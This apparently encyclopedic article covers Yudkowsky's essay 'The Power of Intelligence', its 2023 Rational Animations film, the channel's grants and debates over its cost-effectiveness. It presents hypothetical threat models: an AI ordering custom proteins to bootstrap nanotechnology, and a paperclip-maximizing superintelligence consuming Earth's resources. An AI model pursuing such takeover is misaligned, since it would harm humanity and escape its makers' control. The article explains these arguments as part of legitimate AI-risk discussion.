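# "The Power of Intelligence": Yudkowsky's essay and the Rational Animations video

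## The 2007 essay and its argument

*The Power of Intelligence* is an animated film that the YouTube channel Rational Animations released in 2023. Its script is an essay of the same title, little more than a thousand words long, which the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007. Yudkowsky argues there that humans owe their power to intelligence and not to strength or natural weapons, and that people who doubt an artificial mind could do much in the world are underrating intelligence itself. Writer, the user who announced the film on the Effective Altruism Forum, summed up its subject as "just how powerful and dangerous intelligence is". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it is a main source of money for work on AI safety.)

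### The author, his institute and the text

Yudkowsky was 27 when the essay appeared and had never attended college. *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview in Scientific American, counts him among the smart people whose beliefs the interviewer found preposterous, but also calls him "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence, both human and artificial". Yudkowsky writes on his website that he has plenty of friends in academia but does not work within it. However, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his ideas in the most widely used AI textbook, as Rob Bensinger points out in *Minds*, an introduction to one part of Yudkowsky's collected essays.

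In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They meant to build an AI themselves. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose they stated on their tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the institute reworded this as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and added the aim of fostering a research community. By then it had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, had gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor and adviser, and ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Very few others worked in the field, and in a five-minute talk from 2007 Yudkowsky said that almost no one was paying the problem serious attention.

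The institute's founders meant something fairly narrow by the "Singularity" in its name. Yudkowsky takes his version from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself to become smarter, and repeat this until it was far more capable than a human. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The result would be a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only be able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky called research on this problem "Friendly AI" theory. He doesn't use the words "superintelligence", "AGI" or "alignment" in the essay, and writes instead of "an Artificial Intelligence" or "a true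 AI".

The earliest recorded date for the essay is 10 July 2007, on a blog the institute had started that year. Timelines lists it as the oldest surviving post there. Yudkowsky published most of his writing from the period on a different blog, Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he used those posts to seed LessWrong, the online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place. The collected essays, which readers call the Sequences, came out as an ebook in March 2015. The table of contents at Read the Sequences places "The Power of Intelligence" in the third book, *The Machine in the Ghost*, as a standalone "Interlude" between Bensinger's introduction and a run of essays on how evolution works.

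The text of *The Power of Intelligence* on MIRI's page must have been edited since 2007. Yudkowsky mentions investors who ask what will follow if "the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" builds a true AI, but no institute had that name until 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired the Summit the month before, and that the institute changed its name as part of the deal so that people would stop confusing the two. The text of Yudkowsky's 2007 talk contains the same anachronism. Copies of the essay also differ in other small ways, such as "an intelligence explosion" in one where another has "the Singularity", but none of these differences changes the argument.

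### The view from the savanna

Yudkowsky begins by observing that nothing about a brain's appearance suggests power. It is about three pounds of wet, greyish, wrinkled tissue, and anyone who found one lying in the street would try to keep it off their shoes. Aristotle thought it was an organ for cooling the blood.

The essay then goes back five million years, to a world where predators have teeth, claws and muscle, and their prey have shells, horns, venom and camouflage. Every advantage is countered, so when one species grows a shell, another evolves to crack it, and when one becomes poisonous, another comes to tolerate the poison. Each species keeps to its own niche. Anyone who had watched for long enough would have concluded, with excellent evidence, that no ultimate weapon or defense could exist.

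The "Squishy Things", Yudkowsky's name for the ancestors of modern humans, enter this world with no armor, claws or venom. An imaginary observer considers what they might one day do and rules it all out. The observer reasons that they could not set off a nuclear explosion, since they are not radioactive. They could not work stone on any scale either, because that takes steel and they have no way to get it. Their bodies do not excrete steel, none lies on the ground, and no animal's body gets hot enough to melt metal. The observer finds the idea of them controlling DNA even more absurd, because a finger is far too big and reaching for a gene would be like trying to pick up a hydrogen atom. The observer grants that fingers and DNA exist in the same universe under the same physical laws, but insists that there is no way to get from one to the other.

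The passage works because each objection is correct as a remark about bodies; no human has ever excreted steel, for example. The observer's mistake is to assume that a creature can achieve things only with its body, or with a body that evolution has improved. Humans actually progressed through fire, then furnaces, then tools for making better tools, and none of those steps was visible in their anatomy.

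The observer also has a view about speed, and Yudkowsky's joke about it has real numbers inside. A Planck interval, the smallest unit of time that physicists derive from the basic constants of nature, is about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. A year is about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so it contains about 6 × 10⁵⁰ Planck intervals, which the observer renders as "six hundred trillion trillion trillion trillion". That sounds like ample time for something to happen. But the observer adds that nothing ever happens in less than six hundred *million* trillion trillion trillion trillion of them, which is 6 × 10⁵⁶. The division is simple:

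(6 × 10⁵⁶) ÷ (6 × 10⁵⁰) = 10⁶ years

The observer's seemingly precise predictions rest on the rule that nothing important happens in less than a million years. This is reasonable to believe after eons of watching evolution, but it fails completely as a forecast. People went from the first farms to aircraft in about ten thousand years, a hundredth of the supposed minimum. The observer predicts that the Squishy Things will need at least another ten million years before they can fly across continents, because "no one could have that much sex". Ten million years is twice the time between the essay's opening scene and the present day.

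Yudkowsky then asks his critics to explain again why an AI could do nothing interesting over the Internet until a programmer built it a robot body. In his view, they have repeated the observer's mistake of treating what a body can do now as the limit of what a mind can bring about.

Yudkowsky offers no route of his own in the essay, but he sketched one in the talk. An AI works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order, and has the product shipped back. The proteins assemble themselves into a tiny biological machine, which builds another machine, which builds another, and within days the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. This is speculation about chemistry, and the essay's argument doesn't depend on any of the details. Yudkowsky uses the savanna story to argue that very little follows from a critic's failure to think of a route.

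### What the word covers

The second half of the essay is about what people first think of when they hear the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky thinks many of them think of "booksmarts" and picture a chess grandmaster who cannot get a date or a professor who could not survive outside a university. Because they see intelligence as a talent for exams, they find it hard to be impressed or alarmed by the idea of a very intelligent machine.

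Yudkowsky answers three remarks that question the power of intelligence. When people say that professional success takes more than intelligence, he replies that they talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". Charm is something brains do, so it counts as part of intelligence. When people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that guns did not grow on trees. When they ask where an AI would get money, he replies that the first humans did not find dollar bills fluttering down from the sky. Humans imagined money into existence, and it still exists for them, though not for mice or wasps, because humans still believe in it. The first reply is about the meaning of the word "intelligence", while the other two are historical and trace guns and money back to the minds that invented them.

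Yudkowsky (2006) had made the same case more carefully a year earlier, in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an anthology that Oxford University Press published in 2008. The chapter distinguishes two things called intelligence. One is Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that measures differences between humans. Psychologists derive it from the tendency of people who do well on one intelligence test to do well on others. The other is general intelligence, the capacity that all humans share and that sets them apart from lizards. Yudkowsky compares *g* to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". On a scale that runs from the amoeba to the human being, the village idiot and Einstein both fall within one small dot, and so does a master of politics such as Bismarck. The distinction matters because someone thinking of *g* will picture a superhuman AI as very good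 at chess and abstract mathematics, and will not think of a machine that is superhumanly persuasive or far better than people at long-term strategy.

Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" to mean the general ability to find a course of action that reaches a goal, including social skill, invention and planning. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a later book, he and his co-author complain that English has no standard word for all-round mental competence that is free of the stereotype of nerds and jocks. In the 2007 essay, he counters that stereotype by using human beings in general, the soft-bodied species that left footprints on the Moon, as the model of intelligence, rather than a professor or the Dustin Hoffman character in *Rain Man*.

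Yudkowsky reports that venture capitalists sometimes asked how the institute would commercialize a true AI if it built one. He calls this a framing problem and moves on. The chapter makes the same objection more fully, arguing that AI is not just another expensive gadget and does not belong on the same graph as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because none of those could start doing its own engineering.

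Yudkowsky finds a deeper difficulty behind the investors' question. With some effort, people can imagine how they would reach the Moon, cure smallpox or manufacture computers. A single trick that accomplishes all of these seems impossible, though everyone carries it "a few centimeters behind their own eyes". He tests this intuition by imagining that someone promises a visit to Mars, a grand unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (then a famous open problem about the prime numbers), and cures for obesity, cancer, aging and stupidity. Any one of these might pass as a bold ambition, but the whole list "just sounds wrong". Yudkowsky agrees that it should sound wrong, but because it is too short, and he considers it a failure of imagination to think intelligence good for so little. People have already used this one trick to tame fire, cultivate wheat, build airplanes and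 cure smallpox.

The remaining objection is that nobody knows how intelligence works. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance about a phenomenon is a fact about the ignorant person's state of mind, not about the phenomenon, and writes that "a blank map does not correspond to a blank territory." In the chapter he credits the idea to the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes, who called the error of confusing states of knowledge with properties of objects the "mind projection fallacy". Intelligence put footprints on the Moon whether or not anyone can explain it. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who understood intelligence deeply enough could create and shape it. He closes by comparing it to electricity, except that it is a little harder to work out how to build the generator.

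### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky does not set the argument out formally. Stripped of its jokes it goes roughly like this:

1. The ancestors of humans had no natural weapons and no machines, and their descendants have nuclear weapons, aircraft and some control over DNA. This is history.
2. What took them from the one condition to the other was a general ability to find courses of action that reach goals. This is a causal claim about history.
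3. "Intelligence" is the right name for the whole of that ability, charm and cunning included. This is a claim about what the word covers.
4. An observer who judged by bodies, and by the past pace of change, would have ruled out everything in step 1. This is a thought experiment, and it supplies one half of an analogy.
5. Someone who expects an AI to achieve little because it has no body, weapons or money is judging as that observer judged. This is the analogy itself.
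6. If a person cannot see how a mind would do something, that is a fact about the person. This is a general principle about knowledge.
7. Therefore the lack of a body, or of a method that anyone can name, is no good reason to think that an AI with intelligence in the sense of step 3 would be weak.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same claim as step 2 in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short contribution to a collection of essays about what will change everything. He attributed humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to its muscles or teeth. Yudkowsky mostly takes this as given.

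The argument depends most on step 5, which is also its least secure step. The savanna story shows that a certain way of reasoning failed spectacularly once, but not that it usually fails, since nearly every other animal that looked harmless five million years ago did turn out to be harmless. Besides intelligence, early humans had hands and a very long time to use them.

If charm and strategy count as intelligence by definition, as in the third step, then a machine that can only prove theorems does not yet have intelligence in the relevant sense. The definition does not establish that real AIs will acquire the other abilities, so that still has to be shown separately. The essay also does not argue that a machine with the full range of abilities is near, or explain how to build one. Its conclusion only removes a reason for feeling safe.

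The essay's conclusion is also only about power. Yudkowsky calls intelligence "far more dangerous" than electricity, but he does not argue in the essay that an AI would be hostile or that its goals would differ from those of its makers. Most of the feats he imagines are cures and discoveries, and a reader could finish the piece feeling thoroughly hopeful. In the chapter, he remarks that people underestimate the good effects of AI as well as the bad ones. He discusses motives elsewhere. In the talk, he asks whether an AI with advanced technology would feed the hungry, heal the sick or wipe out the human species. He answers that it probably depends on "the specific makeup of the AI", because the range of possible minds is enormous and all human beings occupy one small dot in it. The case for worry needs this argument as well as the essay's, so Writer told viewers to take the film together with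 an earlier one about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

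## How the essay became an animated film, 2021 to 2023

Writer had the idea of animating essays like Yudkowsky's about two years before the film. In February 2021 he and his girlfriend started Rational Animations to bring ideas about rationality and effective altruism to a broader audience. He wrote the scripts, narrated the first videos and ran the channel, and she did the animation. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, Writer (2021) asked readers which LessWrong posts they wanted to see on the channel and said he would also like to adapt some of the best "historic" ones. A later notice by Ascani, *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit and is looking for board members*, names the founders as Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini, a couple since 2016, so Writer is evidently Ascani.

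The first three animated videos, which Writer called trials, explained Bitcoin, the halo effect (the tendency to credit good-looking people with other virtues) and the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long a job will take). Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were friendly but had doubts. One reader could not tell from the titles what the videos had to do with rationality, and another worried that effective altruism would make enemies if it was publicly linked to the rationality community. A third advised Writer to remove his old Minecraft videos from the channel. Writer changed the titles but defended the Minecraft videos. In one of them he had built a working artificial neuron at the age of 17, and he called it "utterly brilliant, even if I say so myself".

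Writer also decided to credit authors whose articles he adapted, but not to urge viewers to join LessWrong, because he feared that a flood of newcomers would turn it into another Reddit. If the channel became big, he would stop linking to the forums directly. This is probably why the comment he pinned under *The Power of Intelligence* links to Read the Sequences, where viewers can read Yudkowsky's essays without visiting a forum.

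### Grants and staff

The channel's first outside money was $30,000 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund in April 2021. Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager responsible, explained the grant in the fund's report on that round, *May 2021* (2021). He thought the videos were "nowhere near as well-made" as those of Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, and that Rational Animations would most likely never produce much strong content. He funded it anyway because the founders seemed dedicated, understood the ideas and wanted feedback, and because even if the channel failed, they would learn to make videos, which could be useful to other projects. He said he would judge any request for more money mostly by the quality of the work, not by views or subscribers.

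Writer spent the grant on equipment, six months' salary for the animator, and a new narrator. The channel went through several narrators before Miles took over much of the narration. *electroswing's Shortform* calls the change so jarring that the channel should hide or remake its older videos.

In November 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totaling $285,000 for animating videos about AI and AI risk, along with rationality, effective altruism and "transformative technology". It was looking for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks. *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which collects grant records, also lists $400,000 from May 2022. That money probably came from another funder, since Open Philanthropy described its next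 grant as following its November 2021 support.

This money turned a couple's project into a studio. One person had animated every video on the channel until September 2022, when Writer (2022) announced in *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* that he had just hired nine animators and could also afford outside studios. *The Power of Intelligence* followed within nine months. The known grants before the film total $715,000, but they also had to pay for everything else the channel made, and no separate budget for the film is public. Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,000,000 in May 2023, too late to have paid for much of the film.

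The amount of the next grant changed after it was awarded. In February 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended €2,740,000, then about $2.98 million, over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists exactly half that amount, €1,370,000 or about $1.5 million, in *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024), a page updated in January 2025. Good Ventures gives no reason for the cut. A further update in October 2025, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, added about €9,000. Funding totals based on the original announcement are therefore nearly $1.5 million too high.

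By March 2024 Rational Animations was also selling animation and writing services to outside clients. It became a tax-exempt nonprofit that October. vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) quotes the channel's April 2025 description of itself as a remote team of "about 40 artists, writers, and tech dorks" with a particular focus on AI safety. The channel then had 351,000 subscribers. Ascani later reported 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views across all the videos. He was looking for independent board members at the time, because all three existing members worked for the studio and two of them were the founding couple, which made it awkward for the board to decide salaries.

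### A script taken word for word

Until late 2022 the channel had published only explainer videos. Writer used the script contest to widen its range. He offered $5,000 for a new script, which could be a short story or even an anime episode, and $500 to anyone who suggested an existing piece he could use without adapting it. He was already considering the most popular fiction on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Yudkowsky's story "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" became a film before *The Power of Intelligence* did.

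The film was out by the middle of June 2023, since Writer announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum before posting a call for new staff on 16 June. clip.africa's *eliezer yudkowsky*, a page on a site that mirrors videos, gives the film's length as 7 minutes 20 seconds. That fits a complete reading of the essay, which is little more than a thousand words long, at an ordinary narration pace of roughly 140 to 150 words a minute.

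Writer chose the channel's topics in this period with a big spreadsheet, where he guessed each candidate's impact and popularity and, for other people's writing, how easy it would be to adapt. A text that needed no adapting would get the best possible rating for ease. The studio was also short of writers. When Writer advertised for staff that June, only two people were writing for it consistently, and only he was working on scripts about AI safety. A ready-made text by a well-known author must have been welcome.

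According to Writer, the scripts of the pebble film and *The Power of Intelligence* match the originals exactly. The studio later treated Yudkowsky's texts more freely. In July 2023 it released *The Parable of the Dagger*, about a court jester who loses a contest of logic with the king. In *The Parable of the Dagger*, Writer (2023) explains that he cut words such as "said" and "replied", which are redundant when viewers can see who is speaking, and felt "iffy" about cutting even those. He also added a short scene without narration at the end because he thought the video would be far too sad without it.

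*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* followed two months later. Writer made some changes to that text with Yudkowsky's approval, mainly to remove references to other articles. For *That Alien Message*, released in September 2024, the scriptwriter Arthur Frost rewrote the story extensively and Yudkowsky reviewed the result. *The Power of Intelligence* needed less editing because it can be followed without the rest of the Sequences.

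Because the script follows the essay word for word, nobody at the studio could soften a claim or lose a qualification by paraphrasing, and viewers can check any point against the printed text. Writer cared about this link to the text. In *The Parable of the Dagger*, he left in a single "cried the jester in horror", which he defends partly as a sign to viewers that the story comes from something they can read. "The Power of Intelligence" also meets several of the standards he had set for the contest. It opens with a surprise, tells a story, uses concrete details, and is less than half the maximum length.

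Writer had put giving sources for every claim at the top of his list of standards, but "The Power of Intelligence" cites none. This does little harm in an essay that rests on familiar facts about human history, though it leaves curious viewers with nothing further to read except Yudkowsky's other work.

The fixed text is hardest to follow for viewers who have never heard of Yudkowsky. The narration does not explain what the institute is or why venture capitalists would ask it their question, though readers of his blog in 2007 knew both. The joke about Planck intervals depends on one extra "million" in a very long number, which a reader can check but a viewer hears only once. Writer was aware of the general problem. For *The Parable of the Dagger*, which contains a logic puzzle, he suggested watching the video straight through and then again with plenty of pauses.

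The studio could add something of its own only in the pictures. Writer describes the colors as intense and some scenes as unsettling and violent, but still beautiful: "Nature, but softened." The video affected him far more strongly than any other the channel had made by then, and he later listed it among his three favorites for animation. He had found the essay invigorating when he first read it, but afterwards the thought of an alien intelligence taking the planet apart, "almost as inevitable as a law of physics", haunted him for a good while. Yudkowsky's text has no such scene and dwells on cures and discoveries. Writer imagined the threat because of what he already believed about AI, and a newcomer would have no reason to imagine it.

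### The pinned comment

Writer put the missing part of the argument in a comment that he pinned under the video and repeated in its description. He begins with the pebble film. In Yudkowsky's story, a species cares passionately about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members consider a heap of seven correct and a heap of eight wrong, and readers can work out that the correct sizes are the prime numbers. Some of the creatures expect that any sufficiently intelligent artificial mind would build only correct heaps. This is silly to a human reader, because a very clever machine could learn which heaps the creatures approve of without having any goal of building them.

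The story satirizes people who expect a superintelligence to discover human morality and adopt it. It illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence determines how well a mind pursues its goals but does little to limit what those goals are. So no one can infer from an AI's brilliance whether it will care about people. Writer concludes that a powerful AI "will not necessarily share human values", and says that this insight and the one about the power of intelligence are together a cause for concern.

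They are not yet a forecast, because the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which minds are possible, and those include minds that share human values. The thesis would not be alarming if programmers could give an AI the goals they wanted. Writer therefore also needs the premise that nobody knows how to do this.

He introduces it with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that Bostrom made well known. Someone builds an AGI to make as many paperclips as possible. It uses up all the resources on Earth and eventually those of outer space, and humanity dies early in the process. The machine does exactly what its makers told it to do, without any hatred of people. Their mistake was to choose a goal that left out everything else they cared about.

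Writer then argues that the real situation is worse. He says that even "maximize paperclips" was too difficult to program reliably into an AI, given the state of research in 2023. If a paperclip company built a superintelligence tomorrow, he argues, the AI probably would not maximize paperclips, and nobody knows what it would do instead. Human values are far more complicated than paperclips, so he calls aligning an AI with them "daunting". He sees a high chance that people will not survive the creation of AGI unless they solve this problem.

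| Step in Writer's case | Where a viewer meets it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence gives a mind great power over the world | The essay, and so the film |
| A very intelligent mind need not share human values | The pebble film |
| Nobody can reliably give an AI even a simple goal | The pinned comment |
| A powerful mind with other goals would use up what people need to live | The pinned comment, through the paperclip example |
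| Without a solution to alignment, humanity would probably not survive AGI | The pinned comment |

The fourth step gets the least support. The paperclip story shows how one particular goal could be fatal, but Writer has just said that a real superintelligence would probably have some other goal, which nobody can predict. His conclusion requires most of the goals it might end up with to be fatal too. A standard argument for this is that more resources and fewer obstacles help with nearly any aim, so minds with very different aims would all have reason to take what people depend on. Writer leaves this argument out, so viewers have to generalize from the paperclip example.

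Writer's own view of the third step became more complicated within months. Later in 2023 Matthew Barnett, who had written most of one of the channel's explainers, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 model could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people can, and that this was progress on specifying human values. Writer thought Yudkowsky's institute had not answered Barnett's point properly. He suggested summing up the dispute by saying that GPT-4 already contained a nearly good enough picture of human values, but that it still seemed hard to make an AI adopt such a picture as its own goals. On this summary, the complexity of human values looks less daunting than it does in the pinned comment, but it is still difficult to aim an AI at any goal. Writer concluded that people should perhaps be somewhat more optimistic, though he wasn't sure they should be much more so.

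Viewers who watch just the seven-minute film see only the material in the first row of the table. Writer had decided to keep Yudkowsky's text intact, so he could not add the warning to the narration.

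## Reception in the AI safety community, 2023 to 2026

The film drew very little written response, and no commenter disputed its argument. The LessWrong announcement has three comments. In one, Writer describes how strongly the film affected him. In another, a reader was glad to be reminded of the essay and expected to link to the video "a bunch of times in discussions". In the third, the commenter welcomes the channel and recommends its videos on "grabby aliens", the economist Robin Hanson's theory that humanity appeared early in cosmic history because expanding alien civilizations will eventually fill the available space.

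On the Effective Altruism Forum, Writer's post had a score of 59 and no comments in February 2026, more than two and a half years after he posted it. On LessWrong, it ranked eleventh by score among the 17 posts on Writer's page in April 2024. *The Goddess of Everything Else*, another adapted story, ranked first, and a call for new staff ranked second. The other Yudkowsky adaptations on the list ranked lower, with *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* thirteenth and the pebble film last. Many LessWrong readers had known these essays for years, so a film that repeated one word for word probably gave them little to discuss.

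Writer rated the film more highly than the voters did. Some months after its release, the new head of communications at Yudkowsky's institute asked him where to start with the channel. He recommended *The Goddess of Everything Else* if she watched only one video. His three favorites for animation were that video, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* and *The Power of Intelligence*.

There seems to be no published criticism of the film from outside the community. People inside it complained about the channel's packaging. One critic, electroswing, wanted a single face or voice, because popular educational channels tend to take off when viewers connect with a likeable presenter. electroswing also suggested dropping the cartoon dogs and cats, noting that of the eight videos from the previous year, the three least viewed had dogs or cats in their thumbnails and the five most viewed did not. Eight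 videos are too few to show that the animals put viewers off.

### Linking the essays, the films and the forum

In the same conversation with the institute, the maintainer of Read the Sequences asked whether to link individual essays to their animations, and gave "The Power of Intelligence" as an example.

One reader opposed it, having gained a lot from the essays without knowing anything about the community around them. The reader argued that people who join a group often copy its average member when they should aim for its ideal one, and that people who have met few members avoid this mistake. The reader also cited some evidence that students do worse on average after learning their rank, because many had overestimated the competition and worked harder as a result.

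The keeper did not see how a video was relevant and pointed out that every essay on the site already links to its old comments. The reader replied that it was "nothing big", but that the YouTube comments, the quality of the art and the view counter would give a newcomer some idea of the movement's skill and popularity. Someone else liked the proposal. Writer saw no drawback beyond the small changes to the text in some of the other films. The objection seems weak in this case, because seven minutes of animation about prehistoric animals reveal much less about the rationalist community than the old comments do.

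Writer's 2021 rule against advertising LessWrong was meant to keep newcomers from harming the community. In *Should Rational Animations invite viewers to read content on LessWrong?* he asked the forum's users and moderators whether to relax it. In discussions with Open Philanthropy, the channel's main funder, he had come to think that educational videos would do more good if viewers could easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole" afterwards. He expected an essay hosted on LessWrong to draw people in much further than the same essay on Read the Sequences, and hoped that some of them would eventually do alignment research. His main fear was that new users would join faster than the community could teach them its standards, and that the site's best writers would leave. He thought there was about a 70 percent chance that the moderation rules were strong enough.

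He had also set up a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on questions, to forecast how many LessWrong accounts would result from a very aggressive invitation in a video that reached a million views. The invitation would be spoken in the narration, with links in three places. The market's estimate was 679 accounts. At that rate, a video with 290,000 views would bring in about 200 people, equal to two to ten days of LessWrong's ordinary intake, which was then between 20 and 100 new users a day.

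LessWrong's moderators were cautious about taking in many new users. They checked every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and one said that 10 percent more users would not matter much, but several hundred new accounts a day would. Another worried that YouTube, unlike most sources of new visitors, does not select for people who read a lot, although viewers who don't might be put off by the long texts and leave. A third thought the site was not ready for a really large influx, even with its new limits on how often beginners could post.

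Writer found the expected numbers small but agreed to wait. He planned to begin later with a fairly technical video that would appeal mostly to the kind of people the forum wanted. When he released *The Parable of the Dagger* in July 2023, he was still sending viewers to Read the Sequences "for now". This policy may partly explain why there was so little discussion of the film on LessWrong, since nobody had invited its viewers there.

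### The channel's audience

There seems to be no dated public record of how many people have watched *The Power of Intelligence*, but there are dated figures for the whole channel. On 21 April 2025, vidIQ counted 22.9 million views, with about 10,000 added each day. By 17 August 2026, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, the channel had 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views across 118 videos. It gained an average of around 23,000 views a day between the two dates. YouTube Shorts account for 27 percent of all its views.

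The channel's average of 290,200 views per video is a poor guide to any one film, because a single video accounts for about one view in six. That video, "epic conway's game of life", has 5.5 million views and shows a simulation in which simple rules on a grid produce complex patterns. It was a hobby project, made long before the channel had anything to do with AI safety. Writer kept such videos up in 2021 partly because most of his audience at the time came from them.

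OutlierKit's profile of the channel's viewers is an AI's guess based on video titles, descriptions and the other channels they watch. It describes them as 85 percent male, mostly under 35, and "deeply embedded" in the rationalist, AI safety and effective altruism communities. Such an audience would mostly agree with the channel already, but the description can hardly fit most subscribers, since LessWrong had only about 2,000 logged-in users a day when Writer consulted its moderators.

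### What the money bought

In September 2025 Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made the first public attempt to compare such channels by value for money. (Austin Chen posts under his first name.) They wanted to do for AI safety what the evaluator GiveWell does for global health charities, which is to publish estimates that donors can check and change. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

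QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Qa scores the audience. A person chosen at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or talent counts for more. Qf measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average of Robert Miles's AI safety videos. If an evaluator would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles's, the video's Qf is ¼. Qm ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. A donor who mainly wants viewers to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video calling for a pause a Qm of 0.5. Dividing the total by the channel's costs gives QAVM per dollar.

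Abramovitch and Austin rated Rational Animations as a whole and did not score individual films, but the formula is easy to apply to this one. It lasts 7 minutes 20 seconds, and for this channel they assumed that the average viewer watches 33 percent of a video:

7.33 × 0.33 ≈ 2.4 viewer minutes per view

They scored the channel's audience at 4. No channel except Miles's had a fidelity score above about 0.5, so a view of the film would be worth at most about 4.8 QAVM, even with a perfect score for its message. The 33 percent may be too low for a film this short. The YouTuber Michaël Trazzi reported about 40 percent for a good 12-minute video of his own, and at that rate the film would earn 2.9 viewer minutes per view.

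To estimate the cost, Abramovitch first added up the public grants. He counted $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, which matches the three known grants after the last one was reduced, and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, evidently the unidentified grant of May 2022. He added about 10 percent for donors he had missed. The studio then told him that the true total was higher, at $4,395,132.

Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the comparison but came eighth in QAVM per dollar. Abramovitch attributed this to the channel spending "a boatload of money", more than all the others combined. Dividing vidIQ's April 2025 view count by the studio's total spending gives about five views per dollar. If *The Power of Intelligence* matched the channel's average, each dollar bought about 12 viewer minutes before any adjustment for quality. Abramovitch and Austin calculated that paying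 people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 viewer minutes per dollar, and that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. The true figure for the channel's animated films is probably lower, because the view count includes old hobby videos that donors didn't pay for.

### Objections to the ranking

Trazzi, whose own channels had scored badly, was surprised that Rational Animations ranked eighth, since he considered it one of the two best-produced channels on the list. He objected to its audience score of 4, compared with 12 for Miles. He argued that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who show their face, and that this does not make his viewers three times as valuable. (electroswing had wanted a recognizable presenter for much the same reason.) Abramovitch replied that when he asked about 50 people which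 AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, all of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Some of them may also have heard Miles narrating for Rational Animations, so the two audiences are hard to separate.

The dispute makes little difference to the ranking, because the channel also comes eighth on viewer minutes per dollar without quality scores. Nick Laing, a reader who shows the videos to groups of friends, thought the study underrated their quality but was "gobsmacked" by the spending. He would rather give $100,000, which he took to be the price of one Rational Animations video, to the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, whose first big AI video had just done very well.

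Two other readers criticized the use of minutes as the unit. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The long video scores higher under the formula, with 240 million minutes against 200 million, so Kaufman argued that the study's poor results for short videos followed from the choice of unit. Michael Dickens likewise suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Abramovitch conceded that returns diminish, but thought they do so only slightly. He asked when anyone had taken action because of a video lasting a minute or less, and said he would choose 5 or 6 million viewers for an hour over Kaufman's 100 million for two minutes.

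Dickens ranked ten channels by views per dollar, ignoring length, and Rational Animations came ninth. It also came ninth under both methods he tried for combining views with minutes. The channel therefore doesn't gain from Kaufman's and Dickens's argument, although a seven-minute film should, at least against three-hour podcasts.

Some of the underlying data were also wrong or doubtful. Miles calculated that the study underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12, because it overstated his funding and left out his many appearances on the channel Computerphile. Austin replied that the cost figure was meant to include pay Miles had given up. Trazzi noticed that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast had closer to 1 million. Abramovitch answered that he had deliberately counted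 the whole channel and was waiting for the institute's own data. Trazzi's figure would lift Rational Animations from ninth to eighth on Dickens's list of views per dollar. The exact order of the channels is therefore unreliable, but Rational Animations confirmed its own spending, and no correction so far comes close to moving it into the top half.

### From watching to acting

A commenter called lilly made a more basic objection. Evaluators often compare health charities by years of healthy life, which are worth having for their own sake. Viewer minutes are more like the number of bednets a charity has handed out, which matters only if fewer people then catch malaria. Abramovitch had no figures for what the viewing led to, though he agreed elsewhere in the discussion that donors really want to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments.

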